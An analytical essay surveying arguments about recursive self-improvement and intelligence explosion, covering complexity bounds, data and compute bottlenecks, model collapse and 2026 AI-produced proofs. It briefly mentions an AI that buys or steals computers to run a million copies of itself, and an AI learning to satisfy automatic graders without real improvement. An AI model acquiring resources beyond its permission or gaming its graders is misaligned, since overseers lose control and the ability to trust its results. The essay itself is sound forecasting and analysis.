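A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post thought @atroyn's argument contained one important truth, that some facts about the world have to be observed. If you flip a coin and don't tell me the result, I can't find it out by building a more intelligent successor, because the successor won't know it either.

If 100 fair coins lie under a cloth, a child and a superintelligence have the same chance of guessing how they all landed: 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10³⁰. A more intelligent successor might find a way to lift the cloth, but then it would be taking in data.

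The same commenter didn't think that people who expect RSI had overlooked this. AIs leave a great deal of existing data unexamined, and the commenter gave the example that no AI had yet watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube. A better AI could learn a lot from that backlog before it needed new observations.

The history of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, contains both situations. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. No one explained this satisfactorily until 1915, when Einstein showed that his new theory accounted for it. A better physicist could have made progress decades earlier without any new data. But the theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could test that only by photographing stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. However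 intelligent they were, they had to wait for a suitable eclipse, and they took the photographs in May 1919.

Anyone who answers the skeptic by pointing to input therefore concedes that a sealed AI can't learn such facts, and that an AI that needs them can improve only as fast as it can get them. The reply also doesn't address the complexity premise, which may be why McCabe rejected that premise separately. It shows that self-improvement can go far, but the need for input gives the skeptic a new reason to doubt that it can happen quickly.

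### Chollet and the brain in a jar

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, made an argument of this kind, without using Kolmogorov complexity, in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He rejected the idea that a "brain in jar" could become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. In his view, a mind, its senses and its environment have to develop together, and improving only the brain is like trying to increase a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with one language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and little knowledge to build on. Chollet concluded that our environment, not our brains, currently limits our intelligence.

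Yudkowsky answered within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agreed that any mind needs some experience to turn general learning ability into skill at a specific problem, but said it doesn't follow that the mind needs a lot of experience, or enough to make progress slow. He suggested that an AI might need three days rather than three decades. It could also read the internet, so it wouldn't start from nothing like the person born 10,000 years ago.

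Earlier in the reply, he uses a biased coin to compare learners that start with different amounts of knowledge. The coin lands heads 73% of the time, and the learner doesn't know this. A rule due to Laplace says that after M heads and N tails, the learner should give heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

This starts at 50%, reaches about 75% within the first dozen flips, and settles near 73% after a couple of hundred. Someone who knew the bias from the start would have only a brief advantage. A general learner can quickly catch up with a specialist in an orderly world.

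The coin example also supports the skeptic. After 200 flips, the estimate is typically off by about three percentage points. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes about 200,000 flips, and a superintelligence that watched the same flips would be no more accurate. Much of medicine is limited by data in the same way. Finding out whether a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 5% to 4% takes thousands of patients and years of waiting, unless someone thinks of something better to measure.

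Yudkowsky's favorite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed human knowledge of the game. He saw no reason a general AI couldn't do the same for reasoning and science. He wrote that humanity also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since there were no aliens to learn from.

But the rules of Go simulate the game perfectly, so the computer could determine who had won each of AlphaGo Zero's games without any outside data. People learned farming and medicine without outside teachers, but they had to discover their mistakes by observing crops and patients, which was slow. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that machines can learn very quickly when feedback is readily available, but not evidence of how quickly the world can supply it.

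Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a virtual world. They have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. Chollet had written that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which would imply that these researchers make no faster progress than ordinary ones. Yudkowsky guessed that they might progress 50 times faster, not 1,000, because they would have to make do with smaller experiments. At that rate, twenty years of work would take about five months. Even if his guess is wrong, it's hard to believe that there would be no speedup at all. But the example is much more convincing with AI researchers, who can do most of their experiments on a computer, than it would be with researchers who test cancer drugs.

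Yudkowsky had once made a much stronger claim about how little data a mind might need. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* quotes a passage from his story "That Alien Message", in which a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, too little for any webcam to detect. A superintelligence might think of both theories as hypotheses, but it would need other data to tell which was right.

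### The 2026 dispute about practice

By 2026, this had become a practical question about companies that use AI to do AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, gives probably the best recent version of the skeptical case in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce an AI that surpasses people in every field.

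Reed's reason is that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies don't have the data to give their models that practice. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. In Reed's example, a language model trained on articles about the card game Dominion learns to write convincing strategy advice, which is different from learning to win.

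The usual answer is that future AIs will learn from far less data. Reed replies that even a thousandfold improvement wouldn't help if there is no relevant data. He doesn't think simulations can supply it either, because an AI sealed in a data center couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was accurate. He adds that some of the data doesn't exist yet, because it depends on choices that customers, voters or opponents haven't made.

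This last point applies the unseen coin example to people. But people are much more predictable than coins. A company with sales records for a hundred similar products can predict a good deal about how the next one will sell. The strength of the point depends on how much remains unpredictable, and Reed gives no estimate. He acknowledges that parts of his case are guesses.

Reed's evidence about testing is more solid. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that used such a grader to improve itself might get better at satisfying the grader without getting better at programming. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

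The best answer to Reed's kind of argument is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies how a transition to very advanced AI might go. It argues that a trained network and the method that trained it generalize very differently. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method that produced it can learn either game. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory. So an AI that has automated AI research could develop a much better learning method on digital tasks, check it on a few real ones, and then learn most jobs from about as much data as a person needs.

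Forethought thinks people could collect this data quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share what makes them competitive, but Forethought expects money, or agreements that keep each company's data separate, to overcome this in competitive industries. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in those industries within about a year.

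Reed was much less hopeful about cameras when he was interviewed for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article by the news site Transformer. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore one and explained what they were doing, he expected the first round of data not to work and many small delays to add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI labs, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts. Neither side has a real example of the learning method that Forethought describes, so Forethought's central claim remains a forecast. But humans show that a physical system can learn that efficiently. Transformer's example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that the self-driving car company Waymo needed for its cars.

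### A longer step or a fixed wait

Forethought also admits that data will slow progress. Today's AIs understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists. And once AIs are better than the best human experts, they can't improve by copying experts and have to produce better training data themselves, which is harder. Forethought argues that these handicaps are about equally large at every stage, so each step takes longer than it otherwise would, but less time than the step before. Forethought would be surprised if the handicaps more than doubled the total time.

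That reasoning works only if the delay shrinks along with the step. Suppose that without any data problems, the first improvement takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. Twenty improvements then take about 24 months. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the twenty improvements take about 36 months and still speed up in the same way. But if each improvement instead requires an extra three-month experiment that nobody can shorten, the twenty improvements take about 84 months. No step can take less than three months, so after the first few, the process hardly speeds up.

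Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if each round of feedback takes a fixed time, progress can't become infinitely fast at any finite date, however quickly the improvements grow. Progress could still be fast by any ordinary standard, so this limit doesn't rule out the kind of explosion Good described. For example, an AI that doubled some useful ability every three months would improve 16-fold in a year and about a trillionfold in ten years.

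Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that data could hold back progress, but that the constraint differs a lot between fields. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models already get around this by making attempts and learning from whether they succeed. AI research offers similarly quick feedback, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see the result. Biology may have to depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

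Even AI research involves some long waits. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Developers might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Faster chips or more efficient training could also shorten it, because the delay comes mostly from limited computing power rather than a lack of observations.

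The two sides disagree less about research outside AI than their titles suggest. According to Transformer, they mostly agree that some experiments will still take years after a fully general AI exists. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow aging. It could instead measure an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, but someone would still have to check that the sign predicts a longer life.

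## The reply that computing time matters more than program length

An AI may have all the information it needs and still lack the time to work out an answer. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, because it puts no limit on how long a program can run. Another objection to recursive self-improvement, that anyone who can make a smarter machine must already be as smart as the machine, ignores it too.

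### Already that smart

This claim came right after the complexity ceiling in the list that Mahoney sent to SL4 in June 2008. He wrote that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent one "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy puts it almost the same way, writing that such an agent "would already be as capable as that new agent", and adds a proof by contradiction:

1. Let R₁ be a program that can't solve some problem X.
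2. Suppose R₁ modifies its own code, and the modified program solves X.
3. R₁ made the modification itself, so the modification could be part of R₁'s own way of solving X.
4. R₁ could therefore solve X after all, which contradicts step 1.

The proof works if "can solve" means "would eventually solve, given unlimited time and memory". But in that sense, the first crude program can already solve everything its thousandth successor solves. The proof therefore sets no limit on how much the successors achieve, because it only counts their achievements as the first program's.

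The contradiction disappears once there is a deadline. Suppose R₁ would need ten years to solve X, but instead spends a year writing R₂, which solves X in a minute. If the deadline is an hour, only R₂ can meet it. R₁ also has to write R₂ only once. A hundred problems like X would take R₁ a thousand years, but R₂ would solve them all in under two hours.

A commenter in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* reduced @atroyn's argument to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could simulate, so it gains nothing by building them. The commenter replied that a machine, once built, may run much faster than its simulation.

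Yudkowsky had dismissed the claim in *Complexity and Intelligence* as the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Einstein's mother didn't design him and he learned physics from other people. Yudkowsky's better example is a self-copying strand of RNA in a tidal pool. Even if a whole planet's ecology is somehow implicit in that strand, the ecology can do far more than the strand "in a given period of time".

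### One game or 10²⁰ games

Another reader of the 2023 post gave the clearest example, comparing two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. One has played a single game against itself, and the other has played 10²⁰. Their source code differs only in the roughly four characters that set the number of games, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal. But the second is much better at Go, and at a thousand games a second, the first would need about 3 billion years to catch up.

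Even Levin's measure Kt, which does count time, hardly separates the two, since a run 10²⁰ times longer adds only about 66 bits.

Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. Starting with no human games, only the rules and a learning method that are both easy to describe, it produces a large neural network that plays better than any person. The standard theories seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues describe as "clearly missing the mark". The network stores the results of a long computation, so AlphaZero doesn't have to repeat that computation before each move.

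The description is short only if someone can repeat the training exactly. Small timing differences among thousands of processors could make the description much longer, but they wouldn't explain the player's skill, since a run with different timing would probably produce a player about as good.

### A billion PCs and three overhangs

McCabe had made a similar point on SL4 about hardware. He guessed that the complexity of a billion PCs is within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's, but said that this isn't true of their usefulness or their "potential thinking capacity". If the PCs are identical, the instruction to make a billion of them adds about 30 bits to the description of one. A PC that checks a billion possibilities per second needs about 32 years to check 10¹⁸, while a billion such PCs that divide the work need one second.

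Not all work can be split across computers this way. AlphaZero can't play all its games at once, because the later ones depend on what it learned from the earlier ones. An AI would also need to get the billion PCs. The reader who proposed the AlphaZero example thought that an AI should count as self-improving if it bought or stole enough computers to run a million cooperating copies of itself. A program sealed inside one machine can't do this.

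The same reader listed three "overhangs", meaning things an AI could do with what it already has but hasn't done:

- It hasn't drawn every inference. An AI that knows the axioms of mathematics doesn't instantly prove every theorem.
- It hasn't examined all the existing data, such as the videos on YouTube.
- It hasn't carried out every plan. An early human-level AI probably wouldn't be doing every remote job on the planet while also starting countless new projects.

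An AI that only became faster could get through more of all three. But only the first is available to a closed system, because the other two require contact with the world.

### Complexity with a deadline

Computer scientists have a version of Kolmogorov complexity that accounts for computing time. Aaronson explained why one might want it in a 2011 essay, *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, which tries to answer a question from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll asked why, when milk mixes into coffee, the cup looks simple at first, complicated while the milk forms tendrils, and simple again at the end.

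Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity can't even capture the growing disorder. If the process is deterministic, the starting state and the number of steps t are enough to describe the cup at any moment, so its complexity grows by only about log t. This is the logarithmic bound again, with steps of physics in place of generations of programs. Aaronson's remedies are to make the process random or to limit the time allowed for reconstructing the state. With a time limit T, the measure becomes

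Kᵀ(x) = the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps.

The proof of the logarithmic bound fails if running time is limited, because it relies on a short loop that repeats the whole history from P₁ onward. If each of a million generations took an hour, the loop would need about 114 years. A one-day limit would rule it out, and the shortest description of the millionth program that meets the limit may be the program's own code written out in full.

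There might still be a shortcut in a particular case, but a short program can print something complex in this sense. It can run every program of fewer than 1,000 bits for a million steps each, then print the first 1,000-bit string that none of them printed. Such a string exists because there are more 1,000-bit strings than programs shorter than 1,000 bits. No program of fewer than 1,000 bits can print it within a million steps, so its Kᵀ is at least 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a billion makes the searching program only slightly longer. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but it needs no input.

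The string it finds is useless, so time-limited complexity doesn't measure ability either. Aaronson had the same difficulty with the coffee, since a measure of interesting structure should be low for a thoroughly mixed cup. He started with "sophistication", roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which a given string is a typical member. Random strings score low because "all strings of this length" describes such a set. Without a time limit, sophistication also stays below about log t after t steps of a deterministic process. Aaronson conjectured that a version with two time limits would rise and fall as Carroll wanted, but he had no proof.

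Finzi and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life as an example of useful structure that comes from computation. A few fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and patterns appear that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power would need only the rules, because it could simulate every cell. An observer with limited computing power does better by learning the kinds of patterns and how they behave, which is more than the rules state.

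Computation can also produce output that a slow observer can't learn from. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string that, as far as anyone knows, no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A short, fast program for that string exists, but people without the key can't find it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models that generate their own training tasks. The tasks must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model's current level.

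The skeptic's argument requires the complexity ceiling and the complexity premise to be true of the same measure of complexity, but this doesn't seem possible with or without a deadline on computing time. With unlimited time, the ceiling is true, but the premise fails for cases such as Yudkowsky's simulated civilization. A deadline makes the premise much more plausible, because a program that has to play Go well immediately probably needs a large network. But the ceiling then fails, because a small program can build that network if it computes for long enough.

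### Short axioms, expensive proofs

Mathematics is a good test of what computing can achieve without new observations. Its theorems follow from short axioms, but finding the proofs may take centuries. Mahoney had included theorem proving in his June 2008 list of tasks that are hard to do but easy to check.

In a comment on *Complexity and Intelligence*, Vorobey pointed out that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof whose Kolmogorov complexity is much smaller than the length of Yudkowsky's post. A short program that checks every possible proof in order would eventually print one. Vorobey wrote that a mathematician shown this proof would find it extremely complicated, and would just shrug on hearing that it came from a short program.

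Nobody could wait for that program to finish. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of just 1,000 bits, and known proofs of the theorem are far longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in 2026. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while writing it.

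They could do this in 11 days because they followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, rather than searching blindly, and built on Mathlib, a large library of formal proofs. The computer verification was new, but the main ideas were Wiles's. According to Anthropic's technical report, people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

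AI agents also produced new mathematics in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model needed 17 more hours to write it in Lean. The work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens, which would take a person about 4,100 years to write at one token per second without stopping. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* put the computing cost at several million dollars.

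The agents spent those 88 hours working out an answer that already followed from the equations and the axioms, so nobody had to measure a fluid. This is the first overhang on a large scale.

But these weren't closed systems. The models had learned from human writing, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Staff also passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed. People also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*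 (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he chose which two ideas to combine, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

In these proofs, however, earlier human mathematics saved the agents time by helping them choose which of countless possible steps to try. If a theorem follows from the axioms, enough computing can in principle prove it without any other mathematics, though that might take far too long. By contrast, no amount of computing can replace looking when 100 coins are hidden under a cloth. The proofs of 2026 don't show how far a sealed machine would get in a few days. AlphaZero is better evidence about that, but only for board games.

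### When the problems themselves are hard

If computing time matters more than program length, skeptics can also argue that the important problems may take too much of it. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, both argued this way. Gwern answers them in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, because twice the work would produce a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent. Naam's more careful version says that each additional unit of intelligence requires more computing than the last, so a fixed amount of computing adds less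 and less intelligence. Gwern accepts that this may be true but sees no reason why the AI must be limited to a fixed amount.

Gwern also reconstructs a more general argument that AIs will make little difference to the world. Many important tasks are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case exactly in a reasonable time. On this argument, the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so its rewards are only slightly greater.

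Gwern disputes almost every step of this argument. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is NP-hard, but researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible length. Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculates from their ratings that Komodo, the best chess program of 2016, would win about 94% of its games against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak and, if draws are ignored, about 99.8% of five-game matches. Myhrvold used chess and Go as examples of what computers can do, although both are hard in the sense the argument relies on.

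These answers refute the claim that hardness alone must keep AI weak. They don't establish that designing better AIs is one of the problems with good shortcuts, and Gwern says that a real limit would have to come from a much more detailed analysis. Unlike the complexity ceiling, this kind of limit would also apply to an AI with all the data it wants. Naam was still arguing against RSI in September 2026, in a guest post called *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

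### Computing power for experiments

Checking a proof takes less computing time than finding it. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. But testing a new way to train AI may require training a large model, which takes many chips and a lot of time.

Economists and AI researchers have argued since 2025 about how much the need for computing time counts against a "software intelligence explosion," in which AIs would keep improving their own algorithms without getting more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections.

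The economists' version of the objection uses a standard formula for combining two inputs. Let C be computing power and L research labor, both equal to 1 today. If they have equal weight, then

speed of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose ρ = −0.2, C stays at 1, and L grows without limit because AIs do the research. L^ρ then shrinks toward zero, and the speedup approaches (½)⁻⁵ = 32. Forethought's discussion of this case gives a limit of about 30, which means that with today's chips, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster.

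At thirty times the speed, a year's progress would still take only 12 days, so a limit like this wouldn't prevent very fast change unless each advance also made the next one much harder to find. The value of ρ is also uncertain. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labor had grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. It would be surprising if one formula with a fixed balance between the two described that whole period.

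Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labor can replace computing power. Their first model suggests that labor can do so easily, in which case a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems. In that model, labor can hardly replace computing power, and adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Their data on wages and research computing were limited, so the choice between the models depends mostly on whether progress requires full-scale experiments.

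A newer estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out this part of the problem. It models how AI improves AI research by taking over more of the tasks and by doing more work per unit of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and it happens in 49% of the simulations. The 49% is not an overall probability, since the model, as Tadepalli says, doesn't describe when a shortage of computing for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

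Some of the most important ideas in AI may be hard to discover in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives two examples that help only in large models: the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network for each input. An AI that could run only small tests might reject such ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find a way around the problem. It adds that some earlier studies underestimated how fast software improves, which would make an explosion more likely. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle the question, and Forethought's researchers discuss the case for making it public. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials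 to measure how well labor can replace computing power.

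## The 2026 version about language models trained on their own output

Training an AI takes data as well as chips. A language model can write as much text as developers will pay for, so they can train the next model partly on text from the current one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists this as one of four ways AI systems now take part in their own improvement. The others are revising their own answers, adapting the software around them and doing AI research.

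In January 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil argued that training models on their own output can't produce an intelligence explosion. An early version of his paper was titled *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. Zenil wrote the latest version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, with Abicumaran Uthamacumaran and Luan Ozelim. It differs a lot from the early version and withdraws two of its claims.

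### A limit on what a model can know

Mahoney's bound limits how complex a program can become. Zenil relied on the data-processing inequality, which limits how much a program can know about one particular thing. Suppose a source X produces some data Y, and a program turns Y into Z without consulting X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves when we describe the other.

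For example, a pollster might interview 1,000 voters, train a model on the interviews and use it to generate a million more. The generated interviews can't reveal anything about the country's voters that the real ones didn't. For a language model, X is the world, Y is the current model, and Z is a successor trained only on the current model's text. The successor can't contain more information about the world than the current model does, so it can't recover a fact the current model has lost, however much text it is trained on.

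This is stricter than the logarithmic bound, because it doesn't allow even a few extra bits per million generations. Random noise doesn't help either, because coin tosses contain no information about voters.

The inequality still limits only knowledge about the source. AlphaZero became a superhuman player even though everything it learned followed from the rules. Yet Zenil's early version concluded that a closed loop can't become more intelligent because it produces no new knowledge. That conclusion repeats the complexity premise, with knowledge about the world in place of program length, and the inequality doesn't prove it.

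### Jackrabbits in the ninth generation

A successor can also have much less knowledge than its predecessor. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when developers repeatedly train generative models on generated data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new texts, fine-tuned the next model on those, and repeated the process.

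They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. By the ninth generation, a model given a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

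Zenil and colleagues calculate one cause exactly. Imagine a very simple model that draws N samples from its predecessor and copies their frequencies. Define its diversity as the chance that two random draws from it differ. On average, each generation multiplies the diversity by

1 − 1/N.

Rare items tend to disappear first. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words, and once it is absent it can't return.

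The loss can be slow, though. Losing half the diversity takes about 693 generations with 1,000 samples per generation, and about 693,000 with a million. If each generation draws twice as many samples as the last, starting from 1,000, the total loss never exceeds about 0.2%. Real networks can degrade much faster, as Shumailov's did, because they also fit their data imperfectly.

This calculation assumes that each generation discards the previous generation's data. When Shumailov's group kept 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data in every generation with adding the generated data to all the earlier data. Their models deteriorated when the data was replaced, but accumulating it stopped the deterioration. They proved that in a simple linear model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion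 to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

Model collapse is a real danger when developers discard old data, but they can easily avoid this because the data is cheap to store and they have little reason to delete it.

### "Math behind PROVES IT!"

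In Zenil's early version, each model learns from a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's output. Zenil argued that the models collapse if the share of outside data falls toward zero. Zenil called such a decline the most realistic scenario for a supposed Singularity, since an AI that became more autonomous would depend less and less on human data. If the share instead stays above some fixed minimum, and the models can fit any mixture perfectly, they come to match the real world.

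A blogger retold this under the headline "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" The blogger wrote that "the universe doesn't give you compound interest on noise" and that Zenil had shown recursive self-improvement in language models to be "mathematically impossible".

Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* answers the post by quoting Zenil, who writes that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". Zenil exempts systems that work with fixed axioms, outside objectives or reliable tests. Web Directions calls the result "a theorem about a system nobody is building". It finds the same pattern in the coverage of two papers about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, where someone proves a theorem about an extreme reading of a claim and the headline leaves out the conditions.

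Mahoney's 2008 definition of RSI had the same weakness, since hardly any real system met it.

Web Directions is a little too lenient toward Zenil, because the claim the blogger exaggerated was already too strong in places. A remark in the early version extends the impossibility to every system whose "ground truth is not strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment", which would include most of science and nearly all ordinary work. The remark gives two reasons: a learned judge may collapse along with the model it judges, and a model may learn to exploit a crude fixed test. Both can happen, but an imperfect test can still give the model information from outside. Clinical trials, for example, are noisy and sometimes wrong, but doctors still learn from them which drugs work.

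### The list of all programs

In the early version, Zenil also argued that a learner could escape the data-processing inequality by searching through possible programs and preferring the short ones. Such a learner uses a list of programs as well as the data, and Zenil counted the list as outside information.

The example was the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that finds the program "print the even numbers" can continue with 10 and 12, which it has never seen, while one that only records frequencies has just the four numbers. Zenil concluded that finding such programs could recover what ordinary training had lost, even with almost no outside data.

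But the list of programs is the same in every possible world, so it can't contain information about which world this is. A learner who prefers short programs is assuming that the numbers come from a simple rule, and can check this only by seeing more of them. In the latest version, Zenil and colleagues keep the example but add that infinitely many other programs produce the same four numbers and then continue differently. They now say that program search is no exception to the data-processing inequality.

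Their other correction concerns the share of outside data, which no longer has to stay above a fixed minimum.

### How much correction is enough

Grounding is correction of a learning system by something other than its own output, such as new data, an experiment or a proof checker. In the simplest case, let P be the true distribution and Q_s the model's distribution at step s. The next model gives weight a_s to the truth and the rest to its predecessor:

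Q_{s+1} = a_s P + (1 − a_s) Q_s.

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{s+1} − P = (1 − a_s)(Q_s − P).

Each step therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a_s. After t steps, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_t).

Suppose the outside weight shrinks as 1/(s + 1), so that it is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The fraction that remains is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

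because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The error goes to zero even though the outside weight does too.

If the weight shrinks as 1/(s + 1)² instead, it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The product is now

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)),

which approaches 1/2. Half of the initial error remains forever, although the model never stops receiving some outside data.

| Outside weight at step s | Error left after 1 step | After 9 steps | After 99 steps | In the limit |
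|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 90% | 39% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(s + 1) | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(s + 1)² | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

As long as no single weight equals 1, the error disappears if and only if the sum of all the weights grows without limit. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though very slowly, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.645.

The correction is right about the initial error, but the early version also assumed that every round adds a new random error of the same typical size. Under that assumption, the average squared error keeps growing with a weight of 1/(s + 1), about a third as fast as it would with no outside data. With a constant weight of 10%, it levels off at about five times the squared error from a single round. A steady supply of outside data is therefore still valuable unless the new errors shrink too, for example because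 each round uses more samples.

The share of real data also doesn't determine the outcome by itself. If a developer keeps one batch of real data, adds one batch from every model so far, and trains the next model on the whole pool, the real share is again 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The first model's mistakes stay in the pool and later models copy them, so the error falls to half its original level after one step and stays there. Gerstgrasser's group avoided most of this problem because their first model learned from real data alone.

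### Working without people

The early version treated autonomy and isolation as nearly the same thing, but Zenil and colleagues now separate them. An AI that ran its own laboratory, read the instruments and threw out theories that failed could work without people and still be constantly corrected. But people who approved everything a model proposed would provide no correction.

Grounding isn't quite the same as being an open system, either. A program that receives only random noise is open, but the noise doesn't correct it. AlphaZero can run sealed inside a computer, and the rules of Go still determine which player won. A proof checker in a sealed machine likewise separates valid proofs from invalid ones, even though it adds no information about the outside world and doesn't raise the complexity ceiling.

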